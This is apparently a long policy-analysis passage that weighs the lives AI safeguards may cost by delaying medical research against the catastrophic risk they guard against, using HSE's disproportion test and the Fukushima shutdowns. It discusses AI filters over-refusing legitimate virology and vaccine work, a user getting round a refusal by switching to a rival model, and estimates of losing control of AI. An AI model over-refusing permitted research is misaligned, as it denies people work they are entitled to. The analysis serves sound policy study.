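Developers sometimes exclude researchers on purpose. ABC Audio's *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) describes a scientist who used Claude to study how bird flu adapts to mammals, from a region where Anthropic does not offer it. Such work could help others to recognise a strain with pandemic potential, or to make one. Anthropic banned the accounts in this and similar cases, but said it was not claiming that the researchers intended harm. It had no reliable way to tell whether this scientist meant well. If so, the ban removed some protection against a pandemic.

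An excluded researcher loses only the difference between the best model and the next best one they can use. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, an Opus model should give a helpful answer to most legitimate requests that Fable blocks. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science* (2026) reports that Claude Science, the company's software for researchers, runs on models including Opus 4.8 and requires no special permission. But Anthropic justifies the restriction by saying that Fable 5 gives a weapon maker significantly more help than other sources would, and it says the same abilities help people develop medicines. If the difference is large for weapon makers, it is hard to argue that it is negligible for medical researchers.

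People refused by one model may also get help from a rival. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how a model refused to help its author with a vaccine. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, then helped to design the parts of the vaccine that the immune system should recognise, and the author is now ready to test them in the laboratory. The safeguard caused little more than a delay while the author switched models. But someone with worse intentions could have switched just as easily, so the availability of a rival reduces both the benefits lost to a safeguard and the safety gained from it.

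Governments can restrict access too. US export controls interrupted the worldwide availability of Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. Turner reported in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that Anthropic was preparing to restore it after the government lifted the controls. Any research lost during the interruption resulted from the government's rule, so a developer should not count it among the losses from its own safeguards.

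### Testing before release

Testing delays a model for everyone who would have used it, while a filter can limit the delay to one group of users. Anthropic estimated that waiting for much better biology classifiers would have delayed the general release of Fable 5 "by weeks or months". Instead, it released the model with a very broad filter and improved the filter afterwards. Programmers and office workers avoided the delay, but biologists had to wait either way.

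Tests can delay a release by less time than they take. Suppose a developer tests a new model for eight weeks, but would need six of those weeks anyway to prepare its computers for customers. The tests then delay the release by only two weeks. Unless the safeguard forbids it, the developer can also use the model internally during the tests, for instance to help build the next one. Later models then need not be late, and medical progress could be delayed by much less than eight weeks.

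On the other hand, if each generation of models helps to build the next, stopping internal use could delay every later generation. According to The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributes most of the recent acceleration in AI to its growing ability to build its successors, and gives this as a reason to slow down.

### Pauses and moratoriums

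During a pause in training, a biologist can keep using the models already on sale, but loses whatever the next one would have added. The loss might be even smaller if the pause is short and engineers use the time to prepare later work and then catch up. In September 2026 Amodei called for model capabilities to improve more slowly, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman and from Elon Musk. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, letting leading companies agree to limit the speed of progress, and seeking agreement between governments.

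Such a slowdown would need rivals to join in. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump rejected the idea for fear of losing ground to China. If one company paused alone, its competitors could probably supply many of the same benefits, and most patients might never notice. Competitors could also create the same dangers, so a fair estimate would have to account for them in both the benefits lost to the pause and the lives it saved.

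A long moratorium is different because it leaves little room to catch up. According to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which opposes a pause, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill that would prohibit building more AI computing power in the United States. The bill could restrict scientists' use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, because both need computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to kill everyone, go further and want a worldwide ban on it with no end date, although they seem to favour building it eventually.

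A pause may also last longer than its supporters intend. In the LessWrong essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on rapidly growing investment that would be hard to restart. On this view, a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest collapse, leaving improvements in computer chips as the only major force pushing AI forward. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the world is unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting, because people would not forget about something so valuable. She considers the stakes of excessive regulation "minuscule" compared with those of too little.

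Both could be partly right. Investors might take several years to return after a pause, which is a long time for a sick patient even if it is short in human history. An estimate of the harm from a pause should therefore use the full delay it is likely to cause, including recovery time, instead of the period written into the agreement.

### Claims about lives lost to delay

The best-known figure comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, from disease, ageing and other causes. He argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might cure all diseases and reverse ageing, so both building it and not building it are risky. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. He responds to the claim that everyone dies if anyone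 builds superintelligence by saying one could equally claim that everyone dies if nobody builds it. wolajacy makes the same point, and concludes that never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting even a moderate existential risk.

The 170,000 figure is the number of people who die each day from all causes. It equals the number of lives lost to one day's delay only if AI would eventually prevent all of those deaths, is certain to do so, and the safeguard postpones the whole benefit by a full day. Bostrom uses the figure to describe life without superintelligence, not to estimate the deaths caused by a particular safeguard. His calculations, which a later section examines, concern the best time to launch. He says they do not by themselves support any policy, because attempts to bring about a pause could have other effects.

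In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI could compress the progress human biologists would have made over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". If he is right, a patient who would have died decades before a cure could live to receive it, and a year's delay matters much more than it does in ordinary medical research. Amodei heads a company that sells AI, but he now wants to slow the technology down, which makes it harder to dismiss his prediction as advertising.

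### What AI has done for medicine so far

The evidence for AI's effect on laboratory work is considerably stronger than the evidence for its effect on deaths. Weidener and colleagues describe BindCraft, a system that designs proteins to attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Its reported success rate in experiments ranges from 10 to 100 per cent depending on the target, without the large-scale screening that such work usually needs. They also describe an automated laboratory in which GPT-5 tried more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of one method of making proteins by 40 per cent. These results speed up early research, but neither is a treatment. Neowin's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences aiming to push AI into biotech* lists Sanofi, AbbVie and Novo Nordisk among firms using Claude that have reported spending much less time on clinical documents,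 which is a claim by the seller and its customers.

A few drugs have gone further. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a drug for it, rentosertib. In 2025, *Nature Medicine* published the results of a trial with 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of about 98 millilitres in the group taking the highest daily dose and fell by about 20 millilitres in the placebo group. With fewer than 20 patients in each group, the trial was too small and too short to show whether the drug prolongs life.

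It can also be difficult to tell how much an AI contributed to a discovery. In 2025, Google announced that its "AI co-scientist" had taken two days to propose an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had spent years reaching the same explanation and had not yet published it. It later emerged that an earlier paper by the same team, which the system could draw on, already contained an important part of the answer. The system may still have saved time by connecting the pieces, but this is a smaller achievement than working out the mechanism from scratch.

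A new drug usually takes about ten years to reach patients, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Bostrom's argument depends on the medical benefits of AI, but even he does not expect systems just short of human-level AI to reduce mortality quickly, because many treatments must go through extensive trials and then take more time to reach people around the world.

Amodei's essay is more optimistic about trials. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect can pass quickly, as the first COVID-19 vaccines did. One reason is that the number of patients needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients. AI could therefore shorten trials considerably if it produced much better drugs, but learning whether a treatment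 is safe after ten years of use would still take ten years unless AI found an earlier sign that predicts the result.

Even with more capable AI, drugs would still have to be manufactured and reach patients. Effective combination treatment for HIV appeared in 1996, but by the end of 2003 only about 400,000 of the roughly 6 million people in poorer countries who needed it were receiving it. Malaria still kills around 600,000 people a year, although doctors can cure it. More intelligence might help with some of these problems, for example by making drugs cheaper to produce, but money and functioning clinics matter more in many places. A safeguard that delays AI does not cause the deaths that result from these shortages.

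### Estimating the deaths from delay

The expected deaths from a delay, D, depend on five numbers:

**D = N × E × T × P × C**

N is the number of deaths per year, and E is the share of them that AI would eventually prevent. T is the delay in years. P is the chance that the benefits arrive at all, and C is the share of the delay that the safeguard causes. For example, if a chip shortage causes four-fifths of a model's delay and the safeguard causes the rest, C is 0.2.

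The eventual share is the right one to use, even though AI would prevent very few deaths in its first year, because a delay moves the whole curve of benefits to a later date. The loss continues until the delayed curve has caught up. Suppose that AI would prevent 1 per cent of deaths after one year, 2 per cent after two, and so on up to 10 per cent after ten years, where it stays. With a delay of half a year, the world is half a percentage point behind while the benefits are growing. Half a point of 62 million deaths is 310,000 a year, or 3.1 million over ten years. The formula gives the same result: 62 million × 10 per cent × 0.5 years is 3.1 million. Only about 230,000 of those deaths would occur in the first year.

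Whatever the shape of the curves, the area between them is half a year multiplied by the final height, because the delayed curve reaches every level of benefit half a year late. Slow clinical trials therefore do not reduce D by themselves, since they postpone the benefits equally with or without the safeguard. They reduce D only if drugs would have spent the delay waiting for trials anyway. If promising drugs already had to queue for trial places, for instance, designing another drug six months earlier would only lengthen the queue, and C would be close to zero.

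For an illustration, take 62 million deaths a year, an eventual share of 10 per cent, a delay of six months, an even chance that the benefits arrive, and a safeguard responsible for a fifth of the delay:

**D = 62 million × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 310,000**

If the benefits were certain and the safeguard caused the entire delay, the last two terms would be 1 and D would be 3.1 million. All the inputs except the number of deaths are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The table applies both sets of assumptions to other delays.

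| Delay | P = 0.5 and C = 0.2 | P = 1 and C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1,700 | 17,000 |
| Two weeks | 24,000 | 240,000 |
| Six months | 310,000 | 3.1 million |
| Ten years | 6.2 million | 62 million |

On these assumptions, even a two-week delay would mean thousands more deaths, although no hospital could identify any of the victims. This is partly why C deserves the most attention when delays are short. Developers can often make up two weeks, which makes C zero or nearly zero, but they are much less likely to make up ten years.

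A filter that blocks a field of research until a better filter is ready causes a delay, so the formula applies to that field's share of the benefits. But if nobody ever improves the filter and no other model can do the work, it lowers E permanently. Suppose that a permanent block on virology kept AI from preventing one death in a thousand. This would lead to 62,000 more deaths a year, or 31,000 with P at 0.5. After ten years at the lower rate, the total would equal the 310,000 deaths from the six-month delay, and it would continue to grow. A modest filter that developers forget to revise could therefore lead to more deaths than a pause that attracts far more attention, which is a good reason to set a date for reviewing the filter.

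The formula is more likely to overstate the loss from a long delay, since it assumes medicine makes no progress without AI. Amodei's prediction allows a rough correction. If AI makes progress ten times as fast as usual, a year without it still brings a year of ordinary progress, which AI would have achieved in about five weeks. A year's delay then moves the curve by about 0.9 years, and D falls by a tenth. If AI only doubled the speed of progress, the curve would move by half a year and D would fall by half.

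D also counts every death equally, however many years the patient would have gained. A cure for a childhood cancer might add seventy years to a life, while a drug for heart failure might add two. Bostrom expects AI to restore people to youthful health. If he is right, each death prevented would add far more years than medicine adds today, and D would understate the loss. D would overstate it if AI mainly helped very old patients live slightly longer.

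## What does the test say when lives are at stake on both sides?

If a regulator counts the people who die waiting for a cure, the gross disproportion test has to compare lives with lives. The result then depends on which option counts as the safety measure. Holding back a new AI system protects people from AI, but releasing it early may protect people from disease, so supporters of either option could claim the extra weight that the disproportion factor k gives to safety.

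### Applying the test in both directions

The derivation below uses HSE's formula, S ÷ G > k, but is original to this report and does not come from HSE or the courts.

Start with a safeguard, such as a hold on releasing a new system. Its safety gain is A, the expected deaths from AI that it prevents. The sacrifice is D, the expected deaths from the delay. The developer's lost money belongs in the sacrifice too. But at the 2003 value for preventing a death, £10bn is worth only about 7,500 deaths, which hardly matters when A and D run to hundreds of thousands. The developer may therefore refuse the safeguard only if

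**D > k × A**

Now take disease as the danger and early release as the measure against it. Early release prevents D deaths and leads to A deaths, so the two quantities change places. Anyone who applies the test this way may refuse early release only if

**A > k × D**

This condition is the same as D ÷ A < 1/k. When D ÷ A lies between 1/k and k, neither condition holds, and the test requires both the hold and the early release, which is impossible.

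The contradiction arises because each course protects against a different danger, so the test applies k in favour of both. At k = 1, the two thresholds meet where D equals A, and the test requires the course with fewer expected deaths. At k = 3, it requires both courses across a ninefold range of D ÷ A, and at k = 10 the range is a hundredfold.

Suppose that a six-month hold lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people by 0.01 percentage points. A is then 0.0001 × 8 billion, or 800,000. Suppose also that D is 310,000, the lower of the illustrative figures for a six-month delay. With k at 10, the developer may refuse the hold only if D exceeds 8 million, and may refuse early release only if A exceeds 3.1 million. Neither condition is met, so the test requires both the hold and early release. Counting deaths equally on both sides (k = 1) favors the hold, which leads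 to 490,000 fewer expected deaths.

If D is 3.1 million, the higher illustrative figure, the hold fails an even count, since 2.3 million more people would die with it than without it. With k at 10, the test still requires the hold, because the developer could refuse only if D exceeded 8 million. The test also still requires early release. The table gives results for other risk reductions, with k at 10.

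| Cut in the chance of catastrophe (percentage points) | A | Required if D = 310,000 | Required if D = 3.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 8,000 | Release | Release |
| 0.001 | 80,000 | Both | Release |
| 0.01 | 800,000 | Both | Both |
| 0.1 | 8 million | Hold | Both |
| 1 | 80 million | Hold | Hold |

The contradiction disappears at the top and bottom of the table. If a hold removed a full percentage point of risk, the test would require it on either estimate of D. But nobody can measure a hold's effect to within a tenth of a percentage point, let alone a hundredth, so a regulator may not know which row applies.

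Comparing holds of different lengths causes another problem. HSE wants firms to compare each option with the present situation and adopt the one that leaves the least risk, unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. Suppose a ten-year hold would prevent 1 million deaths from AI and have a D of 6.2 million, while the six-month hold would prevent 800,000 deaths. The ten-year hold's ratio of 6.2 is below 10, so the test requires it. Yet the extra nine and a half years would prevent only 200,000 more deaths and add about 5.9 million to D, a ratio of 29. A regulator that counted lives on both sides would have to compare each extension with the shorter hold before it.

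### How HSE's rules choose a side

HSE's guidance determines which course counts as the safety measure partly by setting a baseline, the situation against which a measure's costs and gains are counted. HSE says the baseline should normally be the present situation. Before release, this is a world without the new system, in which people are already dying of disease. Holding the system back leaves their risk unchanged, while releasing it adds a danger. The hold is therefore the safety measure, and early release does not qualify for the factor k.

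The position changes once people are using the system. Suppose one hospital already uses an AI system to read scans and another is waiting for it. Withdrawing it from the first or delaying it at the second would cause doctors at that hospital to miss 50 cancers a year. Compared with the present, the safeguard makes the first hospital's patients worse off and leaves the second hospital's patients where they were, though the patients themselves might not see the difference.

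In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) attributes this kind of asymmetry to loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than we like a gain of the same size. People notice when things get worse but overlook the benefits they miss when things stay the same. On this account, a rule that measures everything from the present builds a psychological bias into the law. HSE could answer that the rule is practical, because inspectors can observe present conditions but have to guess what patients would have gained.

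HSE also expects firms to relax existing control measures only exceptionally, according to its note for inspectors of hazardous installations. It gives two examples: new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, and a significant fall in the number of people at risk. A developer that wanted to remove a filter because it was delaying cures could not rely on either example. It could more easily justify replacing the filter with a more accurate one, since HSE allows changes that keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

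HSE also has rules for transferred risk, which is a new or larger risk that a safety measure creates for someone. If the transferred risk comes from the same hazard, the firm subtracts it from the safety gain. HSE gives the example of a ventilation system that removes fumes from a workplace and pumps them outside, where the public breathes them. Applied to an AI hold, this rule makes the gain A − D. With A at 800,000 and D at 310,000, the gain is 490,000 deaths averted, and the developer applies k when it compares that gain with its own costs. With D at 3.1 million, the gain is negative, so the hold does not count as a safety improvement.

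If the transferred risk comes from a different hazard, the firm has to control it separately. A building firm may fix protective fans to its scaffolding to stop falling objects from hitting people in the street, but the scaffolders could fall while putting them up. The firm must reduce the scaffolders' risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If their risk is still greater than the public's when both are properly controlled, the firm should not put up the fans. HSE compares the two risks directly, without applying a disproportion factor to either.

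For AI, this rule would require the developer to reduce D before comparing it with A. Suppose D is 3.1 million, but the developer could preserve four-fifths of the benefits by giving vetted medical researchers access during the hold. D would fall to 620,000, less than 800,000, and the hold would pass the test unless the researchers' access added too much risk. The developer would also have to consider how much AI risk remained after less burdensome safeguards, because a good filter might reduce A enough to make the hold unnecessary.

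Both rules reject a measure once D exceeds A, so where a safety measure endangers other people, HSE does not let k justify one that is expected to kill more people than it saves. HSE's guidance on design, *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, is more loosely worded. It says that measures against one hazard should not "disproportionately" increase the risks from others. It also asks designers to consider any risk added by routine precautions meant to reduce harm in an emergency. A long hold would be such a precaution, causing losses every year to guard against a catastrophe that may never happen.

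### Which rule fits deaths from disease?

Neither rule for transferred risk fits these deaths exactly, because a hold leaves a patient's risk of dying from cancer unchanged, whereas the fumes and the scaffolders' falls are dangers that the safety measure creates or moves. On a strict reading, D is a benefit that the public loses, so the firm leaves it out of its calculation and the test requires the hold however large D is.

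HSE expects firms to assess some risks from external events, such as earthquakes, if the firm can mitigate the consequences. A developer might argue that this includes disease. But an earthquake matters to a plant because it could make the plant dangerous, and most disease has nothing to do with the developer's business. The argument would make every firm that could help sick people responsible for their illness.

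If a regulator decides to count D, the rule for different hazards seems the best model, because disease and AI are different hazards and the rule makes the developer look for ways to reduce the harm from a delay. It fits most closely where a safeguard withdraws a system that patients already depend on. The same-hazard rule fits better in some cases. For example, a virology filter exists partly to prevent pandemics, and if it also stops researchers from developing vaccines, it increases part of the risk it is meant to reduce. The developer should subtract that increase from the safety gain.

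HSE's note for inspectors says that firms should consider an added risk to other people only to the extent that they control it. A developer controls little beyond the release date, so it would have to consider only part of D, and a public authority would have to consider the rest.

### Should a death from AI count for more?

Applying k only to the AI side would avoid the contradiction. A developer would then hold the system back unless D exceeded k × A, and would have no matching duty to release it. With k at 10, this would count ten deaths from delay as equal to one death from AI. Since HSE's factor is meant for monetary costs, a regulator would need some other reason to give one group's lives more weight than another's.

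Many people think it is worse to kill a stranger than to fail to save one. On this view, a developer whose system kills people has harmed them, while a developer that waits has only failed to help. Some philosophers defend precaution this way, arguing that the duty not to harm outweighs the duty to help. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* gives a strong reply. A government acts when it imposes a regulation, so any deaths that result fall under its duty not to harm, while its reason for regulating comes from its duty to help. If the distinction matters here, it seems to count against the regulation.

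This reply may go too far. A government that stops a company from endangering people is enforcing the company's duty not to harm them, and few people would say that a government kills the patients who reach hospital late because of a speed limit. But stopping somebody else's ambulance is worse than declining to drive one, and a government that forbids a company to release a cure comes close to stopping the ambulance. The distinction is also weaker when the danger is misuse. If a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen, the terrorist does the killing, and the developer is mostly at fault for failing to prevent it. So the argument gives a developer that holds back voluntarily some reason to favour A, and gives a government less, but neither can use it to determine whether the right weight is 2 or 10.

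Consent provides another reason. A patient who takes an experimental drug accepts a risk to their own body, but nobody can accept the risk of an AI catastrophe on behalf of 8 billion others. Patients have not agreed to wait either, though, and some would gladly take the risk. If everyone had a veto, neither release nor a hold would be permissible. Consent still seems to favour the people at risk from AI somewhat, because the developer would create their risk, while nobody imposed the disease on the patients. But this is largely the distinction between killing and failing to save again, so the two reasons should not be counted separately.

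A developer keeps much of the revenue from an early release, while everyone bears the risk, much as with the unsupported mine roof. However, most of the people who could die from AI could also die from a disease that AI might cure, so their lives, unlike the miners', are on both sides of the calculation. Some people would face the danger without receiving the benefit, such as patients in poor countries whom a cure might not reach in their lifetimes, and their position supports giving A extra weight. Having someone else estimate D is a better way to deal with the developer's interest in the result than raising k, which would make up for a biased estimate only by luck.

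Finally, a hold is easier to reverse than a catastrophe. A developer can end a hold at any time, but it cannot recall a model once people have copied it, and nobody could recover from human extinction. A patient's death during a hold is just as irreversible for that patient, but if the hold turns out to be unnecessary, society can still release the system and save later patients. This argument is strongest for short holds, because a long pause may be hard to reverse if investment collapses.

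### What a delay can teach

Irreversibility matters most when waiting would provide better information. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a new technology that could raise productivity across the economy but also do harm, and assume that society learns about the risks over time. They find that the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the possible harm is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly. Delaying such a technology forgoes more benefits, but a mistake would also do more damage.

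In that model, society learns simply because time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by doing, in which a firm learns more about a technology by scaling it up. In this model, the technology is either good or bad, and a firm that has scaled it up cannot scale it back down. The firm wants to move faster than society would like, because it ignores some of the harm or receives too much of the gain. Going slowly keeps open the option of stopping if bad news arrives, but if good news arrives instead, society has lost some of the early benefits.

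Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy guarantees a regulator a better worst-case result than an "adaptive speed limit", whatever the firm knows or wants. This is a cap on how much the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator sets using the evidence so far. The proof does not establish how low the cap should be, since that depends on the regulator's beliefs about the harm and the benefit. But a cap is a useful alternative to a complete hold or a full release, and the contradiction arose from having to choose between those two.

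The value of learning belongs in A, and it can change the result. Suppose there is a 0.01 per cent chance that a new system would kill everyone. Releasing it untested would lead to 800,000 expected deaths. If six months of tests would catch half of such systems, A is 400,000, which is more than a D of 310,000. If the tests would catch only a tenth, A is 80,000, and counting deaths equally on both sides favours release. If they would catch none, A is zero, because testing would only delay the catastrophe by six months.

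The economist Gan (2026) makes a similar point about safety research in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. He separates the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, which builds up every month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger model, which depends on the size of the advance. Slowing down adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, so a slowdown in which researchers learn nothing could increase the total risk.

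Gan's numerical scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost all mental work, and there is a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of it. The regulator limits the danger each month and allows a delay of at most 12 months, which makes 30 months available in total. To stay within the danger limit, researchers must cut the danger from the final model by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety research, so they need at least 17.2 months. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

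One plan in the scenario is to do safety research first and then repeat the full-speed schedule, using as much of the growing computing supply as it needs and leaving the rest for more safety research. At the lowest productivity for which the plan works, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. These figures are not estimates of the actual risk. Gan says nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

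His result can still help show when the choice of k matters. Suppose a one-year delay removes nine-tenths of the risk, roughly as in the scenario, that losing control would kill everyone, and that D is 6.2 million, the higher illustrative figure for a year. If the risk at full speed is above about 0.9 per cent, A is more than ten times D, and the test requires only the delay. If it is below about 0.009 per cent, the test requires only the release. Between these figures, a k of 10 on both sides produces the contradiction, and an even count switches from favouring release to favouring delay at about 0.09 per cent. Someone who believes the 75 per cent figure can support a delay without giving extra weight to deaths from AI, while someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would reject a one-year delay even with k at 10 on the AI side.

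Rivals also affect what a delay achieves. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that all developers observe and a pause by the leader alone. If AI at full speed would take 18 months to pass through its most dangerous period, the chance of global catastrophe is 6.7 per cent with a mutual pause of 24 months and 2.3 per cent with one of 36 months. A leader that pauses alone has about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, and the chance of catastrophe is 29 per cent even if it spends that time on safety and starts at the best moment. If the dangerous period would take 36 months at full speed, the chances for these three pauses are 26.1, 10.3 and 49 per cent respectively. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about danger, but the chance of catastrophe is much lower when developers pause together for both lengths of the dangerous period.

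The best reply to the argument for waiting is that some dangers appear only when people use a system. If regulators learn mainly from experience, delaying adoption also delays the discovery of harm, and releasing systems is safer early on, while they are weak and developers can still withdraw them. This is a good argument for limited early releases, but it does not apply to a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it, and it is weaker when people can keep using copies of a model after its developer withdraws it.

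A regulator that includes learning in A should not also raise k because of learning, just as analysts should not count uncertainty twice. Once learning is set aside, along with the part of irreversibility that comes from losing the chance to learn, the remaining reason to raise k is mostly the difference between killing and failing to save, with some allowance for people who face the danger without the benefit. These reasons support a weight somewhat above 1 for deaths caused by a developer, but they do not seem strong enough to support 10, especially when the regulator expects the delay to lead to millions more deaths than it prevents.

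### Precaution on both sides

People who favour AI safeguards often appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that regulators should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. In its strong form, the principle requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein argues that this version is useless because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Strict testing of new medicines, for example, protects people from dangerous drugs but also keeps effective drugs from patients who need them. He calls the benefits these patients lose "opportunity benefits".

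The two-way derivation gives a numerical version of this objection. The gross disproportion test is less vulnerable to it than the strong precautionary principle, because the test still gives an answer when one danger is much larger than the other. Sunstein accepts weaker forms of precaution, and finds it sensible to act against potentially significant risks when the costs of control are not excessive or grossly disproportionate, which is close to the rule in Edwards. His objection applies when regulators leave some of the deaths out of the calculation.

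Steel rejects the defence that precaution should apply only to the danger under discussion, since there is no good reason to ignore a plausible and serious harm from the precaution itself. Under that defence, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation to prevent infection could ignore the antibiotic resistance that heavy use causes. A regulator that said its job was to prevent deaths from AI, and that patients were somebody else's concern, would make the same mistake.

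Steel tries to rescue the precautionary principle with a requirement he calls consistency. Any version of the principle states how bad a harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution to take. Under consistency, a regulator may not rely on a version that would also recommend against the precaution it is meant to justify. Under a second requirement, efficiency, the regulator should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass. This might favour a more accurate filter over a pause if both met the safety target.

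A version of the principle that forbids any policy with a credible chance of leading to 100,000 deaths rules out early release because of a possible catastrophe. It also rules out a six-month hold with a D of 310,000, so it cannot justify the hold. If the threshold is 1 million deaths, the hold passes when D is 310,000 and fails when D is 3.1 million. Demanding stronger evidence does not help much, because the evidence that AI will cure diseases is also incomplete. If the regulator required proof of both the catastrophe and the cures, the principle would recommend nothing, and Steel rejects versions that let scientific uncertainty prevent any action against a serious threat.

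The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes two decision rules some philosophers use to interpret precaution. One is the maximin rule, which chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use it only under certain conditions, one of which is that people care relatively little about gains above the minimum the rule guarantees. A patient with a fatal disease cares a great deal about such gains. Steel notes that Gardiner also requires the precaution to be certain to prevent the catastrophe, and a hold that removes 0.01 percentage points of risk is very far from certain to do so. Everyone could still die after the hold, so its worst outcome is no better than that of early release.

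Minimax regret chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between what happened and the best that could have happened. It gives lost benefits some weight, because a hold may turn out to be unnecessary. But the largest possible regret from the hold is 3.1 million deaths, and the largest from early release is nearly 8 billion. Because the rule ignores probabilities, it cannot distinguish reasonable precautions from absurd ones, and it chooses the hold even if the chance that the hold prevents a catastrophe is one in a trillion.

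Steel's approach lets the regulator choose a different harm to avoid. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the regulator would first choose a safety target, then use the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice. If the target is to avoid human extinction, no number of ordinary deaths from disease counts as missing it, and the principle can recommend a hold. Patients would have good reason to object to that target, and the regulator should have to defend it openly. Even then, the hold would pass only if delaying AI did not create a credible extinction risk of its own, for instance by leaving people less able to stop a pandemic.

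## What happened when earlier safety measures cost lives?

Regulators have faced decisions before in which either choice could cost lives, and economists have since tried to count the deaths. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan and Germany closed nuclear power stations and replaced them with more expensive or dirtier electricity. A stricter US drug law in 1962 slowed the arrival of new medicines. In March 2021, much of Europe stopped using a COVID-19 vaccine because of rare blood clots.

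### Nuclear closures in Japan

Before the Fukushima accident, nuclear power supplied about 30 per cent of Japan's electricity. By May 2012 every reactor was offline, and power companies were burning imported coal, gas and oil instead. Household electricity prices rose 38 per cent in the Tokyo region, compared with about 15 per cent in regions that had used little or no nuclear power.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) uses this difference between regions to estimate how many people the higher prices killed. It draws on monthly figures for Japan's 21 largest cities from 2007 to 2014. The government had to approve every price change, and companies had to justify it by their costs, so the increases did not simply reflect demand. Households cut their electricity use by about 3 per cent for each 10 per cent rise in price, roughly two months later,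 once the bills had arrived. A day below freezing raised the monthly death rate by about 0.7 per cent, mainly through heart disease and strokes, and by more where electricity cost more. On these figures, higher prices led to 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 over four years. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the four-year total was over 4,500.

Neidell and colleagues compared the winter deaths with deaths from the accident. Researchers had projected about 130 eventual deaths from radiation, and a newspaper survey of local authorities attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation. Neidell and colleagues concluded that closing the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), a later version of the study, still reports the winter deaths, but its abstract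 omits this comparison.

The gross disproportion test requires a different comparison, because closing the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The safety gain was the chance of preventing another one. If a second accident would also have killed about 1,360 people, the closures would have had to prevent more than three such accidents in four years to save as many lives as were lost because of them. With a disproportion factor of 10 in favor of safety, preventing one every twelve years would have been enough. Japan had run commercial reactors for about 45 years and had had one accident on this scale, so the closures fail the test even with that factor.

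That result depends on the next accident being no worse than the last. During the crisis, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst case in which people up to 250 kilometres away, including those in Tokyo, might have had to leave. The count of deaths also omits the more than 150,000 people who did leave their homes. Most of the deaths linked to the accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a safety measure. Whether it saved more people than it killed depends on how much radiation exposure it prevented.

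### How sure are the Japanese figures?

Besides raising prices, the closures led the government to ask households to save electricity and to advise them to set air conditioners at 28°C or use fans instead. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, compared regions with different savings targets and estimated that the energy-saving campaigns led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year, mostly from summer heat. This is almost seven times the yearly figure implied by Neidell and colleagues' national estimate. He and Tanaka attribute only 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use to higher prices, which may explain why Neidell and colleagues' study of prices found deaths from cold but not from heat.

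Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues found the opposite in *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster*. Before the earthquake, the risk of death in the 15 prefectures that later cut their electricity use most was 8 per cent higher on a very hot day than on an ordinary summer day. Afterwards it was only 2 per cent higher. In Tokyo, the amount of electricity people saved made no significant difference to deaths from heat.

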